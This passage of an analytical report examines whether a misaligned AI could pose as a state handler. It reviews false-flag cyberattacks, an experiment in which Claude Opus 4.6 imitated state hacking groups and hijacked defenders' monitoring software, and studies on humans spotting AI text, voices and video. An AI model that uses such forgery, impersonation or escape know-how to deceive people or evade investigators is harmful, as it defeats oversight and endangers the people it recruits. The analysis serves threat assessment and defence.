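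The most direct evidence came from people inside or close to the sponsor's organisation. In the Jundallah case, CIA officers observed the recruiters. OCCRP reports that the Dossier Center, an independent Russian news outlet, obtained documents showing that a GRU unit had repeatedly organised sabotage in Europe through recruits from social media. Unlike an intelligence service, an AI acting alone has no staff who may leak or defect, although its developer may hold records of what it did.

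Even successful investigations can be slow. Latvian authorities charged four people over acts of sabotage that included an arson attack in autumn 2023, but they did not detain three of the suspects until spring 2025. RUSI found that countries on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia faster and more openly than many western European governments, which are more cautious about the legal and political consequences. Poland could therefore accuse Russia on the same evidence that another government would treat as an unsolved case.

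### The cases nobody attributed

The datasets make attribution look more reliable than it is, because researchers can include a case only after it has been attributed. Suppose police arrest a hundred recruits and trace forty to Russia. A list of Russian cases will contain only those forty, and anyone who reads only the list will think every capture led to the sponsor. ICCT acknowledges this problem and expects the true total to be higher than its count. Of the 41 incidents it added in its latest update, 29 had happened earlier but came to light only later.

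Figures from Germany suggest how many incidents ICCT's list may be missing. ICCT lists 15 incidents there over four years, but German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, and they rarely identify the perpetrators. Even if all 15 incidents had happened in 2025, they would be less than 5 percent of that year's suspected cases.

However, many of the 320 cases were probably not Russian, so that percentage is not an attribution rate for Russian operations. The 320 include repeated sightings of unidentified drones, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Clean Energy Wire's *German police records hundreds of sabotage acts against critical infrastructure including energy* (2026) gives almost the same total, 321, and reports that police had connected some of the cases to Russia. In the state of Hesse, authorities attributed most sabotage between 2015 and 2024 to far-left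 extremists, according to osna.fm's *Germany Faces Surging Critical-Infrastructure Sabotage, Majority Linked to Ultra-Left Militants*. The numbers have stayed high. Hromadske's *Germany records 165 suspected sabotage cases and more than 1,000 suspicious drones* (2026) reports 165 suspected cases since the start of 2026.

The German figures also help mainly in estimating the chance of capture in the exposure formula. They suggest that many saboteurs avoid arrest, but provide little evidence of how often an arrest leads investigators to the sponsor.

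RUSI comes closer to answering that. It reports that prosecutors often charge low-level recruits only with an isolated offence such as arson or vandalism, and not for their part in a wider operation. Some of those cases presumably ended in a conviction with no finding about a sponsor. In RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'* (2026), Zoe Neiman explains that an arson attack may at first look like insurance fraud, and an attack on a mosque like the work of a local extremist. Police then investigate it as an ordinary local crime. A capture clearly doesn't always lead to the sponsor, but neither publication counts such cases, and nobody has measured how often it does.

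Kevin Riehle objects to the term "disposable agents" for a related reason in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (The Moscow Times, 2026). In his view, people who use it focus on the recruits who got caught and overlook those who have moved on to more complex work. He cites Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home. Shii later worked as a linguist for American army counterintelligence and did serious damage. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, was more optimistic in 2024, saying that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and that "we are able to roll them up pretty effectively". But he could judge only by the recruits his service and its allies had found.

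The datasets may also include successful false flags, which ICCT and Schuurman would have counted as Russian. OCCRP's reporters showed officials from five security agencies a conversation with a Telegram recruiter, and four agencies confirmed that it closely resembled known Russian recruitment. The reporters did not establish who ran the account, and nobody has connected it to a particular act of sabotage. The recruiter may well have been working for Russia, since a channel associated with the Wagner mercenary group had advertised the account, but the resemblance shows only that the recruiter behaved as Russian recruiters do.

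### Whether software could play the handler

The same conversation shows how little some handlers have to do. The reporters invented a 26-year-old Estonian with a job, a family, hobbies and a false identity document, because they didn't know how closely the recruiter would question him. The recruiter asked for basic details, proof of identity and military experience, and soon offered money for violent crimes. He was brisk and sometimes rude. The account was called "Privet Bot", but only its opening menus seemed automatic, and a person apparently wrote the rest. Participants in RUSI's workshop who had contacted recruiters under cover also met almost no checks.

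A current language model could handle such an exchange without difficulty. It is less clear whether an AI could do the work of a case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and looks after secret sources. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, argues that AI could help with every stage of this work. One system could keep up hundreds of conversations at once, each through a persona with its own history, and could appear on video as a person who doesn't exist. It would remember every detail of its cover story, which might prevent some of the lapses that Schuurman found among Russian officers.

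SCSP nevertheless maintains that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of an AI making friendly small talk for months until a potential source trusts it. SCSP drew on workshops and published material and did not test either claim on real sources. It proposes that the AI find and approach people, while a human officer approves each recruitment and takes over the most sensitive relationships. In the paper's fictional example, the AI contacts a foreign researcher online, and a human officer posing as a corporate recruiter then meets him.

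Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, is also positive about AI's persuasive powers. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, he writes that the best models already rival people at persuasion in limited settings. He suggests that an AI could handle first contact with "walk-ins", strangers who turn up offering secrets, because most are unhelpful and some are dangerous. He writes about collecting secrets and deliberately leaves aside sabotage and other covert action.

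Mulligan also gives a reason to expect persuasive AI to undermine itself. He divides a message into a part that reflects the truth and a part that is pure persuasion. The listener hears only the two combined, so she can't tell whether the message convinces her because it is true or because the speaker is skilful. The larger the persuasive part, the less she should change her mind. If a false promise sounds just as good as a true one, hearing the promise should not affect her beliefs at all. Mulligan concludes that, as persuasive AI spreads, it may be rational for people to put less trust in anything they don't hear in person.

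Mulligan's argument is about what a careful listener should do, but many of Russia's recruits were willing to commit crimes for strangers who had given them no reason for trust. The argument matters more for partners who have a lot to lose.

### Petty recruits and serious partners

A petty recruit can do his job without knowing who his sponsor is. He wants a few hundred euros, the job will be over in a day, and he may prefer not to ask. Some recruits don't get the money they were promised. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car instead of €10,000. Such recruits can still do a great deal of harm. ICCT found that payments often rose as tasks escalated from small errands to major arson or explosives attacks.

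An armed group or a government official risks much more. The leaders of a militia may lose their organisation if they work for the wrong sponsor, and an official may spend decades in prison. Such partners have reason to ask for meetings, guarantees and proof of who they are dealing with. Jundallah's officials met people who carried American passports. Dieter S., who planned attacks on NATO bases and railways in Germany, had fought in a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier and had stayed in touch with his former commander. The Soviets first ran Shii by radio, but once he seemed productive, they handed him over to an officer who met him in person. When some of their German agents disappeared, the Soviets sent undercover officers to look for them.

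States can also give recruits things that messages alone can't deliver, such as legal relief or refuge. ICCT found several people who had been convicted or were wanted by Russian authorities, suddenly disappeared from wanted lists, and then turned up in Europe as saboteurs. The Polish railway suspects could flee to Belarus. If an AI posing as the Russian state promised to cancel an arrest warrant, the partner could wait to see whether the warrant was cancelled.

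SCSP acknowledges that a source who risks their life may need direct contact with a human. It adds that a source who discovered the officer was a machine might feel deeply betrayed and would probably stop cooperating. A partner who felt betrayed might also go to the police, and his account would damage the AI more than a courier's because he would know he had been dealing with an AI.

An AI could send a human broker to the meeting. The partner would then have met a real person, but Jundallah's experience shows that this proves little about which government, if any, the person represents. The broker would have to know more than a courier, so his arrest could do the AI more harm. The meeting would also give others the kind of chance to observe that CIA officers had in London.

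Serious partners are also better able to investigate the sponsor. Mitsuhashi Masao, another Japanese prisoner whom the Soviets recruited and sent home, secretly worked for the Americans while his Soviet handler believed Mitsuhashi was a productive agent. An official whom Viktor approached could likewise work secretly with his own country's intelligence service, which could then study Viktor for months while helping to write the official's replies.

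## What forged evidence has achieved in state cyberattacks

### How investigators attribute an intrusion

In most of the sabotage cases, investigators could question a recruit. After a cyberattack, they often have only computers to examine, so an attacker who wants to mislead them has to forge evidence.

Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) describes attribution as a judgement made in layers. At the technical layer, investigators ask how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational layer, they ask what kind of attacker would have had the necessary skill, preparation and inside knowledge. At the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why. The answers usually become less certain from the technical layer to the strategic one. For example, a log file may establish how an intruder entered a network, but not why a government wanted him there.

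The easiest evidence to forge is what the attackers' own computers leave in their malware, which may include a user name, a language setting or the time at which somebody compiled it (turned the source code into a working program). ICRC (2019) notes that these details are good indicators only if the attackers overlooked them. Kaspersky's *Threat actors master false flags tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2016) describes attackers planting false timestamps and phrases in other languages. Working hours are also easy to fake. American prosecutors observed that a group of Chinese military hackers switched off their control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time, a pattern that anyone could reproduce by keeping the same hours.

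Code is harder to judge as evidence of who carried out an attack. Many attackers use Mimikatz, a free program that steals passwords from a computer's memory, so finding it does little to identify them. Rare code is stronger evidence. Researchers linked the spyware Duqu to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. But once rare code has been used against a victim, other people may obtain and copy it.

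Infrastructure, meaning the servers and internet addresses behind an attack, is harder to forge. To frame another group, an attacker has to rent servers from the providers that group uses or break into the group's own. The attacker also needs a connection to control the operation, and that connection may lead back to him despite the false clues.

An attacker can pretend to be less capable than he is, but not more capable. Rid and Buchanan point out that Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges it targeted, and probably some centrifuges to test it on, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. Motive is also hard to imitate, because the attacker has to choose targets that the supposed sponsor would want to hit.

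Secret intelligence is probably the hardest evidence to forge. In the late 1990s, intruders stole data from American government networks in a case known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators looked beyond the affected computers to intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. These sources allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A forger would have to plant evidence inside the accused government to mislead such an inquiry.

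Few incidents receive this much attention. Rid and Buchanan write that the damage often determines how much effort goes into an investigation, and that a company may ignore an intrusion that did no obvious harm. An attacker who keeps each intrusion small may therefore need only forgeries that are easy to make.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), a statement by the Moscow-based security company, reports that display monitors and Wi-Fi stopped working, visitors couldn't print their tickets, and ski lifts failed at several resorts. The organisers restored their systems within hours, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary by a NATO-affiliated research centre.

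Within days, different research teams had blamed North Korea, China and Russia. Later that month, Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined the clues and found them all inconclusive.

The case against North Korea was based on similarities between the malware used in the attack and that of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to the country. Both used the unusual file name "evtchk", and both erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. But another company had already published these details, so anyone could have copied them.

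Two clues pointed to China. The malware shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group associated with China, but that tool was based on Mimikatz. The malware also generated encryption keys with a function that the security company Intezer had seen only in malware from APT10, another group associated with China.

The clues pointing to Russia were Olympic Destroyer's similarities to NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread from Ukraine in 2017. Both programs moved through networks and passed on stolen passwords in similar ways. Olympic Destroyer also contained four pieces of a published Windows exploit that NotPetya had used, but it never ran them. Talos thought the author had probably included them to mislead analysts, though they might have been left over from an abandoned feature. Britain later attributed both attacks to the same Russian unit, so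 the unit may have planted a clue to its own earlier work. If so, it might have done this partly to make any real similarities look forged too.

Kaspersky had meanwhile found what looked like much stronger evidence against Lazarus. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add a short record, called the Rich header, to the files they produce. It lists the tools used, their versions and how many components each one produced. This combination varies between projects, so analysts can use it as a kind of fingerprint. On 13 February, Kaspersky's researchers noticed that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that deletes files, exactly matched one from Lazarus and matched no other file known to the company.

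Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, explains how they showed that the header was a forgery:

1. The header listed the components of a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. That description fitted the Lazarus program.
2. The wiper referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. The wiper's start-up code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
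4. An almost identical program built with Visual Studio 2010 had a completely different header.

Somebody had therefore copied the header from the Lazarus program into the wiper. The researchers also found a second version of the wiper with its genuine header, apparently compiled less than two hours after an attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. They inferred that the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to replace the header.

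Kaspersky's two accounts differ on how close the forgery came to working. According to the company's statement, its researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then rechecked the header because the motive didn't fit and because they had found other inconsistencies while investigating on site in South Korea. The blog post says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. If the statement is right, evidence that was harder to forge made the researchers doubt evidence that was easier to forge. The attackers might have avoided the mismatch by building the wiper with the older tools.

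### From disproof to accusation

Kaspersky published its findings on 9 March 2018, four weeks after the attack. It left open who was responsible, but noted that the attackers had used two internet services previously used by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28. At that point the attackers' cover had failed, but nobody had officially identified their sponsor.

That took another two years and seven months. On 19 October 2020, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) named Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, as "almost certainly" responsible, which it defined as a probability of at least 95 percent. It added that the unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment the same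 day. All six defendants lived in Russia, and Moscow denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

The false flag may not explain the whole delay. The British statement also lists other attacks by the same unit, and the time Britain took to publicly blame the GRU for them varied widely.

| Attack | When it happened | When Britain named the GRU | Approximate delay |
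|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid (BlackEnergy) | December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 months |
| Ukrainian power grid (Industroyer) | December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| BadRabbit | October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
| Winter Olympics | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months |
| British defence laboratory | April 2018 | October 2018 | 6 months |
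| Georgian websites | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |

The statement mentions a disguise only for the Olympic attack, yet Britain took longer to name the GRU for both attacks on the Ukrainian grid than for the Olympic one. Governments evidently have reasons for waiting other than a disguise. Researchers had linked the Olympic attack to Russia before Britain and the United States officially did. Talos warned in 2018 that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources might be the least willing to share what they knew, because doing so could reveal their methods.

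Western governments were therefore unsure for at most the 31 months between disproof and accusation, and officials may have known much sooner. The difference would matter for a misaligned AI, because a government could start looking for the AI's machines only after identifying it, but could do both without telling the public.

### An invented group and a borrowed one

In an interview with The Cipher Brief (Carnegie Endowment, 2017), cyber policy researcher Tim Maurer described two ways to run a false flag online. The attacker can invent a group that claims responsibility, or make the attack appear to come from a real one, for instance by using its malware. Maurer said the second way is more dangerous for others, because a victim who retaliates will hit whoever the attacker was imitating.

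On 8 April 2015, hackers disrupted the French broadcaster TV5Monde's programming and took over its social media accounts. They posed as an invented group, the CyberCaliphate, and claimed allegiance to Islamic State. CFR's *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, an entry in a database of cyber operations, says the French authorities at first believed the claim.

The cover failed because the attackers reused infrastructure. Security Affairs' *The France TV5Monde was almost destroyed by the Russian APT28 group* reported that the security company FireEye found the CyberCaliphate's website on the same server, and with the same registrar (the company that registers a web address), that APT28 had used before. FireEye also said that somebody had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard during Moscow working hours, according to The Moscow Times, but a forger could easily have faked both of those clues.

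The cover lasted about two months in public. By June, the Paris prosecutor's office was "focusing on the Russian angle", The Washington Times (2015) reported. Investigators could learn little from motive, as the head of TV5Monde said he had no idea why Russia would attack the station. In October 2018, Britain listed the CyberCaliphate among the names used by the GRU, according to Digital Watch's *UK and partners attribute series of cyber-attacks to Russia*. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) officially blamed the GRU on 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack.

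In another case, Turla, a group that Western agencies suspect is based in Russia, broke into the systems of Iranian state-linked hackers. It took their tools, the keys needed to operate them and lists of their victims. It also used the Iranians' control servers to send its own malware to targets. RFE/RL reported that the attacks would have appeared Iranian to those targets.

*Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), an advisory by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how the centre and the American National Security Agency told Turla apart from the Iranian group it was exploiting. On some computers, a tool was installed from an address associated with the Iranians, and servers associated with Turla later connected to it. Turla also entered the Iranian control panels from its own servers. On one victim's computer, investigators recovered a log of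 Turla searching more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors. Turla would not have needed to search if the Iranians had been cooperating, and the agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla was using their tools.

The agencies were themselves slow to understand the case. The NCSC published advisories in November 2017 and January 2018 on two of the tools as part of Turla's activity, and did not announce until October 2019 that the tools were very likely Iranian in origin. The NCSC says Turla was seeking better access to its targets, so misleading investigators may have been only a side benefit.

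A borrowed identity could make an innocent state's denial much less convincing. An Iranian official who checked his hackers' servers after one of Turla's attacks might have found records of the attack there, whereas a foreign service accused of employing Viktor would find nothing in its files. An attacker who uses another state's real servers also has to forge fewer details that an analyst could test. But the attacker still has to connect to those servers from somewhere, and that connection exposed Turla.

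### What the exposed cases leave out

Investigators saw through all three disguises, but this is weak evidence that false flags usually fail, because a false flag enters the public record as one only after somebody has exposed it. Successful ones are recorded as unsolved or as the work of whoever the attackers framed. The lists of Russian sabotage have the same bias.

The operations that were exposed are also unlikely to be typical, since more careful attackers would be exposed less often. In each case the attackers made an avoidable mistake: they copied a header into a program it didn't fit, hosted a fake group's website on familiar servers, or connected to stolen machines from their own.

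Rid and Buchanan are more optimistic, arguing that adversaries "reliably make mistakes" and that one mistake is enough for investigators to uncover an operation. But they also acknowledge that most of the convincing published evidence came from attackers' errors, so the cases they studied are weak evidence of how often attackers make none. Their claim that attribution continues after publication, when new evidence may change the assessment, is better supported. The NCSC corrected its account of the Iranian tools almost two years after first describing them. A forgery has to survive every such review, but investigators who are satisfied with the first answer may never conduct one.

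An exposed false flag can still help its sponsor. Talos warned that a country might deny an accusation by citing mistaken attributions that researchers had published in good faith. Since Olympic Destroyer, any group accused because of matching code can also cite a proven case of forged matching code.

Governments make such denials easier when they ask the public to take their word for an accusation. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* compared statements from several countries and found that only some mentioned evidence or gave a probability. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, the United States included no supporting evidence in its October 2016 statement officially blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, so readers who doubted the accusation had little to check.

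### When a state is legally responsible

A government can publicly accuse another state on whatever evidence it finds persuasive, but holding that state legally responsible requires more. The usual guide is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, quote its position that an origin in government systems is "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State". An outsider may be controlling those systems, as when Turla used Iranian servers. Malik and colleagues therefore look for several independent clues that point to the same state, none of which would be enough alone.

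They also distinguish whose system carried out the operation, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment, since one finding doesn't establish the next. In their view, forensic evidence has settled that NotPetya was a Russian system, but no public document shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine. The technical evidence on Stuxnet is strong, but no public record identifies the unit or commander that authorised it. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* similarly distinguishes the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible.

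The legal test also depends on who acted. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its military. It is responsible for a private group's operation only if it had "effective control" of that operation. The International Court of Justice set this test in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, and found that even financing and equipping the rebels and helping to choose their targets did not meet it.

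An AI acting alone could completely separate the three findings. Suppose a military deploys an AI for cyber operations and it begins attacking targets that nobody chose. Investigators might establish whose system it was and who deployed it, but find nobody who ordered the attacks. On Malik and colleagues' reasoning, the state would still be responsible because its military deployed the system. The military commander might not be personally liable, since an AI may act so fast that the commander has no warning before the harm is done.

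If the AI had instead escaped from a private company and broken into a ministry's servers, the attacks would still come from a government system, even though the state had neither deployed nor commanded the AI. Officials who treated the servers as proof that the state was responsible would be accusing a government that the AI had also hacked.

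## Experiments on AI imitating state hackers and people

People forged the clues in Olympic Destroyer and the other disguised cyberattacks. An AI that posed as a state would have to deceive the same kinds of investigators and also convince its partners that they were dealing with a person. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately.

### One model playing five hacking groups

Security analysts often compare intrusions by technique, such as how the intruders got in or how they obtained passwords. The MITRE Corporation maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers these techniques and lists the ones each known group has used. Analysts use these lists to help identify who is behind an intrusion, but anyone can read a group's list and try to copy its techniques.

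*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could imitate state hackers. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a long prompt based on one group's public profile and told it to act as that group. They did this for three Russian groups (APT28, APT29 and APT44), the Chinese group APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus. All attackers on the same network otherwise received the same instructions.

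The experiment used two simulated networks, and an AI defender had half an hour to prepare before each attack. Opus 4.6 was the defender in half of the 20 runs and a much smaller model in the other half. Each run lasted about six hours.

In all ten runs on the first network, which imitated a technology company, the attacker compromised the network, taking over between 2 and 12 of its roughly 20 computers. This network had few internal barriers and default passwords on its security tools. All ten runs on the second, a military exercise network with strong internal barriers, ended in defence or stalemate. The classification was a little loose. An attacker that took two machines on the company network counted as successful, while one that took two on the military network counted as defeated because it got through only after the defender's session had ended. Even so, the network's layout clearly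 mattered more than which group the attacker was imitating.

### What a match of 55 to 80 percent means

Balassone and colleagues then checked what share of the techniques used in the company runs appeared in the assigned group's public profile. If an agent uses ten techniques and seven are in its group's profile, the match is 70 percent. The match would still be 70 percent if the profile listed 50 techniques, even though the agent used only 14 percent of them.

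| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Of these, on the group's list | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Russia) | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 (Russia) | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 (China) | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Russia) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude from these figures that AI fundamentally undermines the practice of identifying attackers by their techniques, and makes false flags trivially easy for anyone with access to a model.

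The figures alone can't support that conclusion, because they don't show how well each run matched the wrong groups. Suppose the agent in the example was imitating group A. If only two of its ten techniques are on group B's list, an analyst has some reason to suspect A. If seven are on B's list too, the techniques give no reason to prefer A to B, even though the match with A is still 70 percent.

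Balassone and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the technique lists in their appendix allow a rough version. Across all its runs, the agent playing Lazarus used 26 techniques from the Lazarus list, and about 20 of those are also on the list for APT41. Only two of the 26 are on none of the other four lists, and both are very ordinary: looking up basic information about a computer and changing a user account. Much of the match with Lazarus may therefore exist only because hacking groups do similar things.

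The researchers also never ran an attacker without a profile. Such a run would have shown how much of the match came from imitation and how much from the way Opus 4.6 attacks networks anyway. The behaviour they identify as specific to one profile is less distinctive than it sounds. For example, they associate the reuse of stolen password data with APT28, but their records show that the agents playing APT41, APT44 and Lazarus did it too.

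The labelling is another weakness. The same language model that carried out the attacks read the logs and labelled the techniques, and a human supervisor then reviewed its report. If the logs showed which group the attacker was imitating, the labels may have been biased towards the techniques listed for that group.

Balassone and colleagues concede that AI attackers may be hard to tell apart because the emulation is "too generic", not because it is too good. If an AI's intrusion looks like the work of Lazarus, investigators may accuse North Korea, whereas a generic intrusion gives them no one to accuse. The AI would then be anonymous, but it would not have shifted the blame to someone else.

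On the military network, the agents rarely got far enough to imitate anybody. Most scanned for openings and guessed passwords, in one case more than 80,000 times, and used only 4 to 8 percent of the relevant techniques in their profiles. An intrusion stopped that early gives analysts little evidence for attribution, regardless of who the intruder is imitating.

### A habit found in no profile

In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to issue commands. No group's profile includes this behaviour, but agents playing all five groups independently did it. It may have helped them stay hidden, since the defenders trusted commands from that software. In three company runs, the defender never noticed the attacker.

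An investigator who saw five supposedly unrelated groups do the same unusual thing might suspect that one model was behind them all. If so, the disguise would have failed because the model kept its own habits. But the network may explain the coincidence just as well. The monitoring software had a default password and controlled many other machines, so a competent human intruder might also have chosen it. Testing different models and human attackers on the same network would help to separate these explanations. Balassone and colleagues used only one attacking model, and say that the convergence might be partly specific to that model.

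Nobody asked human analysts to attribute the runs. A fair test would mix the AI's intrusions with records of real ones, remove the labels and ask experienced analysts who was responsible. The experiment also lacked evidence that analysts would want. The agents used no custom malware, which contained most of the clues in the Olympic Destroyer case. They rented no servers, and the researchers chose their targets, so there was no infrastructure or motive to examine. The study therefore tests one part of attribution, probably one of the easier parts to fake.

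Seven of the eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI for cybersecurity and made both the agents' software and the smaller defender model. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. Both companies benefit if customers believe AI attackers are formidable, although the paper declares no competing interests and reports the ten failed attacks as plainly as the ten successful ones. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with other software and got similar matches for APT28 and APT29, but two of the co-authors had developed that software.

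### Telling an AI from a person in text

The evidence on deceiving partners is stronger because researchers have asked people to judge. Most text-based tests follow a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a simpler version of the Turing test, in which the judge talks to either a person or a machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed as human between 6 and 50 percent of the time, depending on its instructions, while real people did so 66 percent of the time. Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) used Turing's full version, in which the judge talks to both at once, with 126 students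 and 158 people recruited online. The 1,023 games lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the same persona, Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56 percent of the time. Without the persona, the rates were 36 percent for GPT-4.5 and 38 percent for Llama. The judges chose ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time, so they were not simply careless.

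Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 people, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and fixing the length at fifteen minutes. A typical conversation now had 22 messages. The models still passed, according to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a statement from UC San Diego, where Jones did the research.

In that statement, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This would be a problem for a misaligned AI, which would have no one to write its personas. A newer experiment gives less reason to expect this weakness. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their test to a model and asked it to write the persona instructions itself. It proposed a casual Finn who types quickly on a phone, sometimes forgets details and doesn't agree too readily. ChatGPT 5.2 then played this character in Finnish,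 a language with much less training material than English.

The researchers had predicted that Finns would spot the machine. In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. Judges who cited colloquial language as a sign of a human writer were right in only 2 of 23 assessments. But the test was small, and its results are compatible with judges being right as often as two times in three. Despite their length, the games averaged only about five questions each. The model may also have benefited from an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

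### What a wary reader could do

Software can sometimes tell an AI from a human when people can't. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The human judges had been right in 55 percent of them. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 percent, but its accuracy fell to 59 percent when the AI had a persona, while GPTZero's stayed about the same.

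A courier who pasted Viktor's messages into such a detector would get a less reliable result, because he would have no human conversation to compare them with. GPTZero was 77 percent accurate on single conversations. If one online handler in twenty were an AI, and the detector were equally accurate for people and machines, only about 15 percent of its warnings would be correct. Even a correct warning would not rule out a person using a chatbot to write the messages.

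Asking better questions may also help. Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, and did poorly when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Few judges used the more successful approaches. People who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at the task.

### Voice and video

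People are also poor at recognising recorded AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a cloned voice to be the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Average accuracy was below chance in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Listeners relied on hesitations and emotion, which current systems can reproduce, and often thought the human recordings were artificial.

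Spoken conversation has been harder for AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no system passed as human more than 38 percent of the time, while real English speakers passed 87 percent of the time and real Chinese speakers 70 percent. Most of the systems dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the gap suggests that an AI able to produce a convincing voice message might still fail to pass as human in a phone call.

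People are worse at recognising fake videos from recent generators than those made with older methods. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 53 percent of the fakes from recent generators, compared with 70 and 75 percent in two collections made with older methods. They called 25 percent of the clips from the most convincing generator fake, about the same as the 24 percent of real clips they called fake. Most of the automatic detectors did little better than chance, although training one of them on newer fakes sometimes helped a great deal.

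Other recent studies found higher accuracy:

- In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 72 percent of fake videos and 79 percent of real ones, and were equally confident about both.
- In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether a video showed the person it named, and were right 73 percent of the time when the video was fake.
- In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people with more experience of AI made fewer mistakes about fake videos.

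These studies all used recorded clips, so viewers could not interrupt, ask an unexpected question or invite a friend to listen, as someone on a live call could.

### From minutes of chat to months of dealings

The experiments may understate how easily an AI could fool a petty recruit, because a judge in a Turing test knows that one of the two correspondents is a machine and is trying only to identify it. Tomas would have no such warning when he answered Viktor's advertisement, and he would be thinking about the money. Hager and colleagues similarly note that their conversations may contain more clues than ordinary ones because the judges were trying to expose the machine.

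An AI would find it harder to fool a partner with a lot to lose than a judge in a Turing test. A judge loses nothing by guessing wrong, so he has little reason to make an effort. He also can't spend a week on his answer or show the messages to a colleague, as a militia leader or an official could. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises published tests, including Jones and Bergen's earlier work, for using a very simple version of the game in which people perform badly.

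Small risks also add up over a long relationship. If a partner has a 2 percent chance each week of discovering that Viktor isn't a person, the chance that he has found out is 41 percent after six months and 65 percent after a year. A fifteen-minute test could easily miss a weekly risk of that size. But the risk might fall with time, because a partner who has received several payments may stop looking for problems.

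Experiments on conversation length can't settle which effect is stronger. Hager and colleagues found that longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real group discussions from generated ones, found no significant effect of length. But even the longest conversations in these experiments were far shorter than a working relationship, and none included broken promises or requests to meet.

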